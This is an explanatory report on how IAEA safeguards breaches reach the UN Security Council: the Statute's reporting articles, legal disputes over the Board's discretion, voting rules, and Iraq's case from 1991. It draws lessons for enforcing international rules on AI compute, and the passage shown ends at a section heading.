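# Reporting nuclear safeguards breaches to the UN Security Council: Iraq, North Korea, Iran and the lessons for international AI rules

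## What nuclear safeguards are and who can penalise a breach

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, or the Agency) is an intergovernmental organisation founded in 1957 and based in Vienna. It had 180 member states in November 2025, according to JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status* (2025). It promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. These checks, called safeguards, consist of accounting, inspections and monitoring. When a state breaks its safeguards obligations, the Agency can establish and announce the breach but has few ways to punish it. The UN Security Council (the Council) decides on binding penalties, which range from trade sanctions to military force. A short passage in the Agency's founding treaty, its Statute, links the two bodies.

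Most safeguards today rest on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. The treaty allows five states to possess nuclear weapons: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other party agrees not to have them and accepts Agency safeguards on all its nuclear activities. In exchange, the treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and the five undertake to negotiate towards disarmament. The five accept safeguards only through voluntary offers covering selected facilities. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and have safeguards only on particular plants and materials. The five states allowed nuclear weapons are also the permanent members of the Council, so each can veto a penalty.

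### What safeguards check

The bargain needs checking because the peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology overlap. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for a bomb, and a chemical plant can separate plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Inspectors therefore track the material. For each area of a plant, they take the stock at the last physical count, add what has come in and subtract what has gone out. The difference between this figure and a new count is the "material unaccounted for". Because no measurement is exact, the difference is seldom zero, and the Agency has to state it with its margin of error. A small difference may come from diversion, a badly calibrated instrument or ordinary measurement error.

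Two agreements determine how much the Agency can see. The first, a comprehensive safeguards agreement, is compulsory under the NPT for states without nuclear weapons and puts all of a state's nuclear material under safeguards. In the early decades, inspectors mainly checked whether a state's declarations were accurate. The discovery in 1991 that Iraq had been seeking nuclear weapons showed that this was not enough, and in 1997 the Agency's members agreed on a model for the second agreement, the Additional Protocol. A state with a Protocol in force reports on far more of its nuclear industry, in some cases from the uranium mine to the waste store, and gives inspectors "complementary access" to more places. If a state has no Protocol, the Agency can still ask for a "special inspection", but its members expect it to do so only rarely.

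The Protocol is voluntary. The safeguards specialist Carlson (2026) counts 55 acceptances among the 65 non-nuclear-weapon states that have nuclear facilities, and notes that Saudi Arabia has long refused. Whether a state has accepted the Protocol greatly affects what the Agency can conclude. For 2024, the IAEA reported that 182 states had comprehensive agreements in force, 137 of them with a Protocol as well. It concluded that *all* nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 of the 182. For another 92, it could conclude this only about declared material. It drew no conclusion for the remaining 15, which still had an outdated form of the simplified rules for states with little or no nuclear material. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) cites similar figures for 2025, with 75 states receiving the conclusion that covers all material and 63 Protocol states still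 under evaluation. So for most states the Agency cannot yet assure others that nothing is hidden, even where it has found nothing wrong.

### Five steps from an inspection to a penalty

A breach reaches the Council through a five-step process. Inspectors detect a problem, the Director General reports it to the Agency's Board of Governors, the Board finds the state in non-compliance, the Board reports the case to the Council, and the Council decides whether to act. Most problems that inspectors detect are never reported to the Board.

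**Detection.** The Statute of the IAEA gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" that they need to account for nuclear material, as far as is relevant to the arrangement with the state concerned. They cannot force their way in, so if a state refuses access, they can only record that they are unable to verify. Inspectors no longer work alone. *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, by the former Australian diplomat Findlay (2015), describes how about 250 inspectors shared the work with analysts who studied satellite images, trade data and intelligence from member governments. An inspector who finds an anomaly first tries to resolve it on the spot. If that fails, the anomaly is reported up through the Department of Safeguards to its head, who sends the Director General a monthly list of open anomalies. Most are minor and have technical causes such as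 broken equipment.

Safeguards staff have to judge which of the remaining cases matter, and they cannot do so from quantities alone. The first gap that inspectors found in North Korea's accounts was 60 grams, below the 100-gram technical threshold for a discrepancy, and staff debated at length before they told the Director General. In the Arms Control Association's *Staying Credible*, Peter Jenkins, a former British envoy to the Agency, infers from past practice that staff have taken a breach further when the state obstructed inspection, when material was or might have been missing, or when there was some sign of interest in weapons. Lesser violations are much more common and appear only in an annual report on safeguards, if they are reported at all. Inspectors cannot make a case public themselves, because safeguards rules reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies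 (2026) forbid the Agency to pass on what it learns through safeguards. The main exception is for the Board and for staff who need the information.

**The Director General's report.** The Director General, since 2019 the Argentine diplomat Rafael Mariano Grossi, leads the Agency's international staff, the Secretariat. The Board appoints the Director General for four years, with the approval of all the member states, and the Statute places the office under the Board's control. The Director General's formal role is only to pass on the inspectors' report, but Findlay shows that the office has considerable discretion in practice. A Director General can call in the state's ambassador, write to a minister or fly to the capital, and an innocent mistake may be resolved that way without marking the state's public record. If the matter goes to the Board, the Director General often briefs it orally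 before reporting in writing, and helps decide the wording. The Director General cannot rule that a state is in non-compliance. Since 2003 the Secretariat has not felt bound to use the term "non-compliance" and leaves it to the Board.

The Board decides whether a state is in non-compliance. It has 35 member states. According to NTI's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*, the Board designates 13 of them, and the General Conference, the yearly assembly of all IAEA members, elects the other 22. The Board generally meets five times a year. Members vote on instructions from their governments. They prefer consensus, but if they can't reach it, a simple majority of those present and voting is enough, and no state has a veto. By 2015 the Secretariat had brought breaches by eight states before the Board. The Board found six of them in non-compliance (Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Romania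 and Syria) and made no such finding against Egypt or South Korea. VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna, still counted six cases in 2022.

After finding a breach, the Board calls on the state to correct it. If the state does not, the Board can suspend the Agency's technical assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment. It can also recommend that the General Conference suspend the state's membership rights, which the Conference can do by a two-thirds majority. These penalties are mild for a government that has built its own enrichment plant and needs no help from the Agency. The Board has mostly avoided even these because, as Findlay explains, the state might retaliate by leaving the Agency and perhaps the NPT, which would end the inspectors' access altogether.

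Reporting a state to the Security Council is a separate step from finding it in non-compliance. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025, then delayed the report for about fifteen months to give Iran time to change course, according to the joint statement of four Western governments in the UK Government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). In June 2026, a Board resolution still left "the timing and content of the report" open (IAEA, 2026). The Board voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against the report but could not prevent it, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts. Such a report goes to the Council, all the Agency's members and the UN General Assembly, whose resolutions on such matters are not binding.

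The UN Security Council has fifteen members. A substantive resolution needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it by voting against it. The Council does not have to act on a report from the IAEA Board. It can ignore the case, as it did for some years with North Korea, or issue a presidential statement, which summarises members' views but is not binding. It can also pass a resolution asking the state to cooperate. To impose sanctions that every UN member must apply, or to authorise the use of force, it must act under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which deals with threats to international peace. The Council can also act before the Board does, as it did with Iraq in 1991.

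Russia and China were outvoted on the Board in September 2026, but they can still veto a new resolution in the Council, and the Arms Control Association judged Council action unlikely for that reason. All five permanent members of the Council are also prominent members of the Board, and their diplomats in Vienna and New York take instructions from the same governments. No court is involved at any stage. Once the Secretariat has delivered its evidence, governments make every later decision, and they may weigh the breach against an alliance, a negotiation in progress or the risk of war.

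### Reporting a case and referring it

Newspapers usually write that the Agency "refers" a state to the Council, as AFP did in its story on the September 2026 vote, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026). Al-Monitor (2026) quotes the resolution as asking the Director General to "report" the matter to the Council, and the Statute uses the same word. Findlay recalls that even Directors General have spoken of "referral", which annoyed the Agency's lawyers.

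The lawyers have a point, because "refer" suggests that the Board hands the case over. The Board reports the case to the Council and continues to work on it. Inspectors keep their duties under the safeguards agreement, and the Director General continues to send reports. The opening of the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) records that the 2026 reports on Iran went to the Board and, in parallel, to the Council. The four governments behind the September resolution told the Board that the resolution "does not close the Board's consideration of this matter", and that the Board could one day decide that Iran had returned to compliance. The Council has considered taking the nuclear file away from the Agency only in the case of Iraq, in 1991, and it eventually left the file with the Agency.

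The Council can add its own demands, for example by telling a state to stop an activity that its safeguards agreement permits. Inspectors must then check two sets of obligations and keep them separate in their reports. If the Council does nothing, the case stays open. The Agency continues its work with whatever access the state allows, and groups of governments may negotiate a settlement outside the Council and ask the Agency to verify it, as happened with North Korea and Iran.

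### Why the path matters for AI, and what evidence there is

An international agreement to restrict the most powerful AI systems would raise the same problem of enforcement. If it limited the use of compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI models), it would need one or more bodies to check the data centres, judge whether a state had broken the rules and penalise any breach. Some proposals copy the nuclear arrangement outright. It is a natural model, since technical inspectors who answer to a political body, backed by the Council, have become the standard design in arms control. Findlay reckoned in 2015 that the Agency had more experience of non-compliance than all other multilateral arms control bodies combined, although that experience came from only eight states.

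Four kinds of evidence bear on how well the reporting path works. The legal texts set out what the Board must do and where it has a choice, but not how governments will use that choice. The records of Iraq, North Korea and Iran cover many years in enough detail to show where each case stalled or moved forward. But these are the most serious cases, and one of them began with a war, so they are a poor guide to how an ordinary breach is handled. Comparing them with Romania, Libya, South Korea, Egypt and Syria, whose breaches brought no penalty, helps to separate the gravity of an offence from the politics around it. Statistical studies and formal models address how many governments never began to cheat because they expected to be caught, which case records cannot show. The results depend heavily on assumptions about what those governments would otherwise have done.

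## What the legal texts require of the Board and the Council

Very little legal text governs how an inspector's discovery comes to be debated in the Council. Most of it is in two articles of the IAEA Statute, which opened for signature in 1956, and two paragraphs of the model safeguards agreement, which the Agency published in 1972. Governments negotiated the Statute before the NPT existed and the model agreement after it, and the two are not fully consistent. The Statute provides that the Board "shall" report non-compliance to the Council, while the model agreement provides that it "may". Much of the legal argument about Iran, South Korea and Egypt depends on that difference.

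### Article XII.C, clause by clause

The drafters of the Statute expected the Agency mainly to run projects, in which it would supply a country with nuclear material and equipment and check that nobody used them for military purposes. They wrote Article XII.C for such projects, and as Findlay notes, the Agency only later read it as covering all safeguards agreements. This is why the article refers to a "recipient State" even though it is also applied to states that have received nothing.

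Under the article, inspectors determine whether a state is keeping its promise against military use and observing all the other conditions of its agreement. They "shall report any non-compliance" to the Director General, who "shall" pass the report to the Board. Read literally, this leaves neither of them any choice, so even an accounting form that arrived a day late would have to go to the Board. This is one reason why the staff have always filtered cases first.

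The Board then has two duties. It "shall" demand an immediate remedy for any non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred". The last six words leave it to the Board, not the inspectors, to decide whether non-compliance exists, and they contain no test for deciding. The Board also "shall report the non-compliance" to the Agency's members, the Council and the General Assembly. The article sets no deadline for the report and makes no exception for a breach the state has repaired, so on a plain reading the Board must report even a state that confesses and cooperates. It did so with Libya in 2004 "for information purposes only", a phrase that appears in none of the legal texts and that Findlay describes as the Board's own innovation. The General Conference, which approves the Agency's other reports to the UN, has no say over these, so the wider membership cannot block or rewrite them.

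The rest of the article covers the Agency's own penalties and uses "may" instead of "shall", so the Board is not required to impose them. It can cut off assistance or recall equipment only after the state has failed to take "fully corrective action within a reasonable time". Article XIX allows the suspension of membership rights only for a state that has "persistently violated" the Statute or an agreement under it.

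These measures are weak even on paper. The Board can ask for equipment back but cannot seize it, and a suspended member loses its vote while its safeguards duties stay the same. The Board also cannot order a trade embargo or give its inspectors stronger legal powers than the state has already accepted. Goldschmidt points out in *Safeguards Noncompliance* that the Agency needs a Council resolution under Chapter VII to get those powers.

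### A second route through Article III.B.4

Article III.B.4 provides another route to the Council. It appears in a list of the Agency's general functions and deals mostly with annual reports to the General Assembly. But it also provides that the Agency "shall notify" the Council whenever the Agency's work raises questions "within the competence" of the Council, meaning questions of international peace and security. This doesn't require a prior finding of a breach. Findlay suggests that the drafters were thinking of events such as a breakdown of the safeguards system. He thinks the article would also suit cases where a state was leaving the NPT to build weapons, or where suspicions were strong but the evidence wasn't conclusive.

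The wording is again mandatory, but the article names only "the Agency" and does not specify who within it judges whether such a question has arisen. In practice the Board does. It cited Article III.B.4 alongside Article XII.C when it found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005. Peter Jenkins, the former British envoy, wrote in his article for the Arms Control Association that Board members have treated the need to inform the Council as their main consideration in deciding whether to make a finding at all, and so have asked whether the breach affects peace and security. They have in effect used the test in Article III.B.4 to fill the gap in Article XII.C.

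### Paragraphs 18 and 19 of the model agreement

The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/153, is a template. The Board asked the Director General to use it as the basis for negotiating with each NPT state that has no nuclear weapons. Its paragraphs 18 and 19 therefore reappear as Articles 18 and 19 of the agreements.

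Under paragraph 18, if the Board decides that an action by the state is "essential and urgent" to verify that nuclear material has not gone into weapons, it can call on the state to take it without delay. It can do so even if the state has started the agreement's procedure for settling disputes, which might take years. The Board can use this power without accusing the state of anything.

Paragraph 19 can lead to a report to the Council. It applies when the Board, after examining what the Director General has reported, concludes that the Agency cannot confirm "that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material. The double negative is deliberate and considerably lowers the burden of proof, because the Agency has to show only that it cannot rule out diversion, not that diversion occurred. A state can therefore meet the condition just by locking out the inspectors. The Board must first give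 the state "every reasonable opportunity" to provide reassurance. It then "may" make the reports described in Article XII.C and "may" apply the penalties in the same article. Neither paragraph uses the term "non-compliance".

The Board can rely on all of these provisions at once, as it did in its June 2025 resolution on Iran. It found that Iran was in non-compliance, that the Agency could not verify that there had been no diversion, and that this raised questions for the Council under Article III.B.4. A government contesting the decision would have had to rebut three separate grounds.

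### A term without a definition

None of these texts defines non-compliance. The NPT does not mention it. The Agency's Safeguards Glossary, which has no legal force, calls it a violation of a safeguards agreement, but "violation" is no more precise than "non-compliance". The glossary's examples include failing to declare nuclear material, obstructing inspectors and interfering with their equipment, but they do not specify how much undeclared material is too much, or how long a delay amounts to obstruction.

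Governments have had chances to fill the gap. In November 2004 Australia proposed to the Board that only breaches with possible implications for international peace and security should count as non-compliance. Findlay objects that the Council decides what threatens peace, and that the size of a breach is a poor guide for the Board. North Korea and South Korea both failed to declare small amounts of nuclear material, but only North Korea's failure turned out to be a sign of a weapons programme.

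Jenkins opposes any precise definition. He argues that the drafters could not foresee every way of cheating, and that a majority of the Board might one day refuse to report a dangerous case because it fell outside the definition. He prefers that the Board work from its own precedents, much as a court does under case law. He admits that this approach has a weakness, because the Board does not publish its reasons. Members can read the same past case in different ways, and a state cannot reliably know in advance which cases the Board will report.

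### Whether the Board must report

The lack of a definition contributes to the main legal dispute, which is whether the Board must automatically report a breach to the Council or may first consider how serious it was, what the state intended and how well the state has cooperated since.

Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the Agency's Department of Safeguards, is the leading advocate of strictness. In *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, Goldschmidt (2009) accepts that the Board may decline to make a formal finding, but argues that once it has made one, it must report to the Security Council, though it can choose when. He complains that governments escape this duty by never making the finding. He thinks they did so for South Korea in 2004 and Egypt in 2005, partly for political reasons, and that this let later offenders argue that they were being treated unequally. He proposes that the Board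 treat any special report on a state from the Director General as a report of non-compliance, unless the Director General expressly states otherwise in it. A cooperative state would have little to fear, because the Board could report it to the Council for information only, as it did with Libya.

Findlay answers that the proposal has a loophole. A Director General who wanted to spare a state could write that the report was not one of non-compliance, which would leave things as they were. The Secretariat might also move awkward cases into its less conspicuous annual report. Goldschmidt replies that the staff would not risk covering up something that later proved to be a weapons programme. That may be too confident, since he also recounts that in 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, avoided the word "non-compliance" in reporting on Iran so as to leave the finding to the Board. If the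 word had automatic consequences, a Director General would have even more reason to avoid it.

In *Defining Noncompliance*, John Carlson, then head of Australia's safeguards office, takes a middle position. He concedes that the wording of Article XII.C seems to cover a failure to observe any condition, but points out that a literal reading would fill the agendas of the Board and the Council with trivia. He relies instead on the Statute's purpose. Because the Statute is concerned with military use and links non-compliance to the Council's responsibility for peace, he infers that non-compliance means a breach with "actual or potential proliferation significance". Relevant questions include whether the state was enriching uranium or separating plutonium, whether the breaches form a pattern, and whether the state hid them.

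Carlson's test requires proof only on the balance of probabilities, which makes it less lenient than it may appear. If a state has left significant material or activity undeclared, and the purpose is not clearly peaceful, he would require the state to prove its innocence. He also reconciles the two texts by reading Article XII.C as meant for clear cases and paragraph 19 as also covering unclear ones. Findlay objects on practical grounds that an accused government would contest every important word in the test, including "significant", "intention" and "pattern", and the Board would return to arguing about the facts and politics of the case.

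Findlay defends the Board's discretion, and he can cite a November 2003 opinion in which the Agency's own lawyers concluded that the Board may decide whether to report a finding of non-compliance to the Council. The Secretariat did not show this opinion to the Board. Laura Rockwood, a former legal adviser at the Agency, argues that the Statute is not self-executing and that the Agency's safeguards relationship with a state rests on their agreement, under which the Board "may" report. She adds that some states with safeguards agreements are not members of the Agency, so the duty to report them cannot come from the Statute. The counter-argument is that the Statute binds the Board whatever agreements the Agency has signed, and that paragraph 19 itself refers back to Article XII.C. Carlson calls Rockwood's point a red herring.

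There is also an objection of principle to discretion, made in 2009 by an international commission on non-proliferation. It argued that the Agency should keep to technical criteria and leave the political consequences to the Council, and it blamed worry about those consequences for the long delay in finding Iran non-compliant. Jenkins replies that governments instruct their delegates on both the Board and the Council, so keeping politics out of the Board's decisions would only deprive governments of a chance to use a delay for diplomacy. Findlay adds that the delegates in Vienna know more about safeguards than their colleagues in New York. He would still like the Board to report every case of non-compliance, if only for information, so that states see it takes violations seriously.

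Both camps accept that the Board decides whether to make a finding. They disagree only on whether the Board could make a finding and then never report it, which it has not yet tried to do. It has delayed a report twice, both times over Iran, but reported in the end. (Iraq was already before the Council when the Board made its finding.) On the wording alone, the strict reading seems better for a finding under Article XII.C, and the permissive reading for a decision that rests only on paragraph 19. In practice, a government that wants to protect an ally will try to prevent the finding, because once the Board has made one, only the timing of the report has been negotiable.

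### What a finding proves in law

Some lawyers object to the weight that governments put on the Board's findings. Daniel Joyner, a scholar of non-proliferation law, argues in Arms Control Law's *Does Noncompliance with a CSA Per Se Constitute Breach of the NPT?* (2013; a CSA is a comprehensive safeguards agreement) that the founders gave the Agency a technical rather than a judicial task. Article XVII of the Statute sends unresolved disputes about its interpretation to the International Court of Justice. A safeguards agreement is a treaty between the Agency and a state, and Joyner knows of no precedent for letting one party to a treaty rule authoritatively that the other has broken it.

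He then compares a finding of non-compliance with a material breach, which general treaty law defines as repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. Because a finding of non-compliance may rest on bookkeeping errors, he regards it as a preliminary technical determination that starts a diplomatic process. In his view, the Agency would allege a material breach only if it suspended the state's membership. He also argues that breaking a safeguards agreement does not automatically violate the NPT. He reads Article III as requiring a state only to conclude such an agreement, and he holds that the duty to observe it comes from elsewhere.

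Carlson disagrees on the last point and treats non-compliance as a violation of Article III, under which states undertake to "accept" safeguards. At a Carnegie Endowment event (2009), the analyst James Acton urged governments to recognise non-compliance as such a violation, but according to the event's summary, they have reached no consensus. The model agreement also weakens the argument about courts. Its paragraph 22 provides for arbitration of most disputes but excludes those over a finding under paragraph 19, so the governments that drafted it evidently meant the Board's findings to be final. The Board may ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, with the General Assembly's authorisation, but is not obliged to.

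Joyner accepts that Article XII.C requires a report, so his argument would not stop one. It would not stop sanctions either, because the Council acts on threats to peace and does not need proof of a treaty breach. The argument matters more for nuclear trade. Some governments refused to recognise Iran's right to peaceful nuclear technology, reasoning that its safeguards breach violated the NPT and so forfeited that right. If Joyner is correct, they had no legal basis for refusing. Iran also rejects the reporting decisions. bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) records that Tehran called the September 2026 decision political and unlawful.

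### How the two bodies vote

A quorum is two-thirds of the Board's 35 members, or 24. A finding of non-compliance or a report to the Security Council needs a simple majority. Abstentions do not count towards it, so a resolution can pass with the support of less than half the Board. This happened in June 2011, when the Board found Syria in non-compliance by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions and one member absent. With 23 votes cast, the resolution needed only 12 in favour.

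The Statute requires a two-thirds majority on the Board only for the budget, though the Board could extend the requirement to other questions by a simple majority. A two-thirds rule would still not have kept Syria from being reported to the Council, since it would have required only 16 of the 23 votes cast. An accused state that sits on the Board, as Iraq did in 1991, may vote on its own case because nothing in the Statute bars it, but it can do little with one of 35 votes.

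The veto in the Council comes from Article 27 of the UN Charter, which requires decisions on matters other than procedure to have nine votes, including "the concurring votes of the permanent members". Since the Council's early years, its members have read this to mean that a permanent member can block a resolution by voting against it, but not by abstaining.

Suppose the Board has reported a state and a member of the Council proposes an arms embargo on it. Fourteen members vote in favour and Russia votes against. The draft has five votes more than it needs and the support of 93 per cent of the Council, and it fails. Other ways of dividing the fifteen votes give different results:

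| In favour | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 permanent member | 0 | Fails |
| 14 | 1 elected member | 0 | Passes |
| 14 | 0 | 1 permanent member | Passes |
| 9 | 0 | 6, including permanent members | Passes |
| 8 | 0 | 7 | Fails for lack of nine votes |

The last row means that seven elected members can defeat a draft by abstaining together, without any veto. A permanent member can block a draft alone. It can also veto sanctions or force against itself, because the Charter obliges a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on measures under Chapter VII.

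Procedural decisions need nine votes and cannot be vetoed. They include what goes on the agenda and who may address the meeting. A permanent member can therefore veto any penalty but may be unable to stop the Council from discussing a report.

The Council can also ignore a report, because the Statute is a treaty among the Agency's members and can impose duties on the Board but not on the Council. Under Article 39 of the Charter, the Council determines whether a threat to the peace exists, and it can treat the same kind of breach as a threat in one case and not in another. Goldschmidt believes this weakens deterrence, since a government can hope that one of the five permanent members will protect it for strategic or economic reasons. He has proposed that the Council commit in advance to fixed responses.

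### Leaving the treaty

A state under pressure can also withdraw from the NPT. Article X recognises a right to do so if the state itself decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state must give three months' notice to the other parties and to the Council, with a statement of those events, but it needs nobody's approval. Goldschmidt, who wants to limit the benefits of withdrawal, calls it an "undisputed right".

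A comprehensive safeguards agreement remains in force only while the state is a party to the NPT, so when a withdrawing state's notice period ends, inspectors lose their right of entry and the Board no longer has an agreement to enforce. North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003, is the only state that has tried to leave the treaty.

Some obligations survive a state's withdrawal from the NPT. The state remains responsible for breaches it committed while it was a party, as the Council affirmed in resolution 1887 in 2009. Older safeguards agreements on particular plants, which the comprehensive agreement had suspended, can come back into effect. Goldschmidt would like states with enrichment or reprocessing plants to sign new "back-up" agreements that would also survive withdrawal. Chapter VII resolutions continue to apply too, because they bind the state as a member of the UN. A state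 can end its membership of the Agency by written notice without leaving the NPT or its safeguards agreement.

Findlay concluded in 2015 that none of the Agency's cases had followed the straightforward course the Statute lays down.

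## Iraq, 1991 to 2003: enforcement that began with a war

Iraq was the first state the Board found in non-compliance and the first it reported to the Council. When the Board did so in July 1991, Iraq had been under a UN trade embargo for eleven months, and a US-led coalition had driven its army out of Kuwait. The Council had already imposed its heaviest penalties in response to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait.

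### What the inspectors missed

Iraq's safeguards agreement dates from 1972. Inspectors checked the material and reactors that Iraq declared at Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research centre, near Baghdad. Much of what outsiders know about Iraq's undeclared nuclear programme comes from *Nuclear*, a chapter of the 2004 report by the Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion.

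In June 1981 Israel bombed the Osirak reactor, which Iraq could have used to try to make plutonium. Iraq never replaced it and turned to enriching uranium in secret. In 1987 it began building a large plant at Tarmiya for electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS), which uses magnets to separate the lighter uranium atoms that a bomb needs from the heavier ones. The next year, German engineers brought designs for centrifuges, which do the same job by spinning uranium gas. By early 1991 the programme employed several thousand people. The IAEA later judged that Iraq had succeeded or nearly succeeded in enriching uranium by EMIS, but that it had made no more than a few grams of weapons-usable material and still faced serious obstacles in building a bomb.

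Iraq had large undeclared stocks of uranium. At a Board meeting recorded in the IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991), the French Governor listed about 100 tons of natural uranium dioxide, two and a half tons of uranium tetrachloride (the feed material for EMIS) and some 500 grams of slightly enriched uranium gas.

In *Timeline Iraq* (2004), Jacques Baute, who directed the Agency's Iraq office, blames the early focus on declared material on most governments' assumption then that a state which had joined the NPT would keep its word. He notes that much of the secret work went on in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, the same site where inspectors were checking the declared material.

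They also missed a breach inside a reactor under safeguards. Iraqi scientists had irradiated uranium there without reporting it and separated about three grams of plutonium, a tiny fraction of what a bomb needs. (FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a compilation of later Agency reports, gives about five grams.) Iraq replied that the quantity was insignificant and that the Agency's staff should have asked the operators to log the irradiation. Germany's Governor accepted that the Agency might have exempted such a small amount if Iraq had reported it, but said a state that wanted to comply would have kept the record without being asked.

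Even accurate accounting would not have been enough. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to seize safeguarded research-reactor fuel and enrich it further for a single weapon. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq lacked a working set of centrifuges and a finished weapon design, and the war ended the attempt.

### Penalties before the finding

The five steps from inspection to penalty took place in Iraq in almost the reverse order.

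| Usual order | When it happened in Iraq |
|---|---|
| Inspectors detect a breach | June and July 1991 |
| The Director General reports to the Board | July 1991 |
| The Board finds non-compliance | 18 July 1991 |
| The Board decides to report to the Council | 18 July 1991 |
| The Council imposes penalties | 6 August 1990 (trade sanctions) and 3 April 1991 (ceasefire terms) |

The Council imposed trade sanctions in resolution 661 because Iraq had invaded Kuwait. Resolution 687, which set the terms of the ceasefire, then used the sanctions to make Iraq disarm. The Council would lift them only when Iraq had given up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. As evidence of a nuclear programme, the Council cited "reports in the hands of Member States", which Findlay takes to mean intelligence. It did not wait for the Agency to verify anything. It gave the nuclear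 task to the Director General, Hans Blix, rather than to the Agency as a whole because, Findlay explains, the United States wanted to keep the matter away from the Board, where Iraq held a seat.

On 18 April 1991 Iraq said it had nothing to declare. Nine days later it listed some material and buildings, most of which the IAEA already knew about. In June, according to an IAEA chronology, Iraqi officials refused inspectors entry to sites at Abu Ghraib and Falluja and moved equipment out. One delegate told the UN Security Council that the team at Abu Ghraib had to stand aside to let heavy moving equipment in. At another site, inspectors photographed a convoy leaving by a back entrance while Iraqi personnel fired warning shots. The photographs helped to show that Iraq had been hiding equipment for electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS), and on 7 July it admitted to a substantial enrichment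 programme.

Blix then reported to the Board after all, because the safeguards agreement was still a treaty between Iraq and the IAEA. The five permanent members of the Council jointly submitted the draft resolution, which the IAEA circulated on 18 July. The Board adopted it that day by 31 votes to 1. Iraq voted against it, and Cuba, Nigeria and Tunisia abstained.

The finding's one legal effect was that the Council, in resolution 707 of 15 August, condemned the safeguards breach as a violation of Iraq's commitments under the NPT, according to the British official Iraq war inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*. The Soviet Governor told the Board that its July resolution had been the basis for that passage. Lawyers still dispute whether a safeguards breach automatically violates the treaty, but the Council treated this one as a violation. The finding did not lead to the embargo or the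 inspections, which were already in place.

### What the Action Team could do, and what it destroyed

Blix set up an Action Team outside the Department of Safeguards, and it reported directly to him. Security Council resolution 687 empowered the team to inspect any location designated by the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), a new body that dealt with Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and missiles. The team was also to destroy, remove or "render harmless" whatever it found, and then to monitor Iraq indefinitely. Ordinary safeguards let a state enrich uranium as long as it declares the work, but resolution 707 required Iraq to halt all nuclear activity except the use of isotopes in medicine, farming and industry. It also stripped Iraq of ownership of the items due for destruction.

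Baute remembers the conditions as close to ideal for an inspector, but the work was still slow. The Council had allowed 45 days to carry out the disposal plan, and the team began with three professional staff. In September 1991 inspectors found a large cache of programme documents. Iraqi officials took most of them back by force, held them for about six hours and removed those on weapon design. The inspectors kept enough to prove that the complex at Al Atheer, which Iraq described as a materials centre, was meant to develop and produce nuclear weapons. Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate's *Iraq's fullfillment of the obligations under section C of UNSCR 687* (1997) records 34 visits by Agency teams up to July 1997 and 573 inspections, not including routine monitoring.

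According to FAS, the inspectors blew up more than 50,000 square metres of factory and laboratory space and destroyed or disabled over 1,900 items of equipment and 600 tons of special alloys. They removed the unused and lightly used reactor fuel by June 1992 and the more radioactive fuel by February 1994, which left Iraq with no known material it could use in a weapon.

Coalition bombing had already done some of this work, and the Survey Group found that it had largely destroyed the EMIS plants at Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat. But the coalition did not know about the centrifuge research site at Rashdiya or the planned centrifuge plant at Al Furat, and attacked neither. It bombed Al Atheer without destroying it, and learned the site's purpose only after the war. The Agency demolished the complex in 1992.

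In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, left Iraq. The government expected him to talk, so it handed over large quantities of documents on centrifuges and weapon design. By October 1997 the IAEA had what it called a "technically coherent picture" of the programme. But it warned in a 1998 report that some uncertainty was inevitable when inspectors try to prove that easily hidden objects are absent from a whole country. The Survey Group did later find that two Iraqi scientists had kept enrichment documents and parts.

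### How Iraq changed safeguards elsewhere

Opinions differ on why safeguards failed in Iraq before 1991. Canada's Governor told the Board that the model safeguards agreement was not to blame, because Iraq had deliberately evaded it. Baute regards the early safeguards as full of loopholes. Canada was right that Iraq had broken the rules, but inspectors also had few ways under those rules to detect it.

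In 1993 the Agency drew up a reform plan called Programme 93+2, which it hoped to complete in two years. North Korea's hidden reprocessing was another reason for the plan. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *International Atomic Energy Agency* (2016), the Agency could carry out the first part under its existing powers, and began in January 1996. This part included no-notice inspections at declared plants and environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces and test the dust for traces of nuclear material. Sampling had already worked in Iraq. The second part needed new legal authority and became the Additional Protocol of 1997. Baute believes that with the Protocol's powers, inspectors would have stopped Iraq from hiding most of its work at Tuwaitha. But the Protocol is voluntary and much weaker than resolution 687, and it does not allow inspectors to destroy anything.

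### Inspectors leave and return

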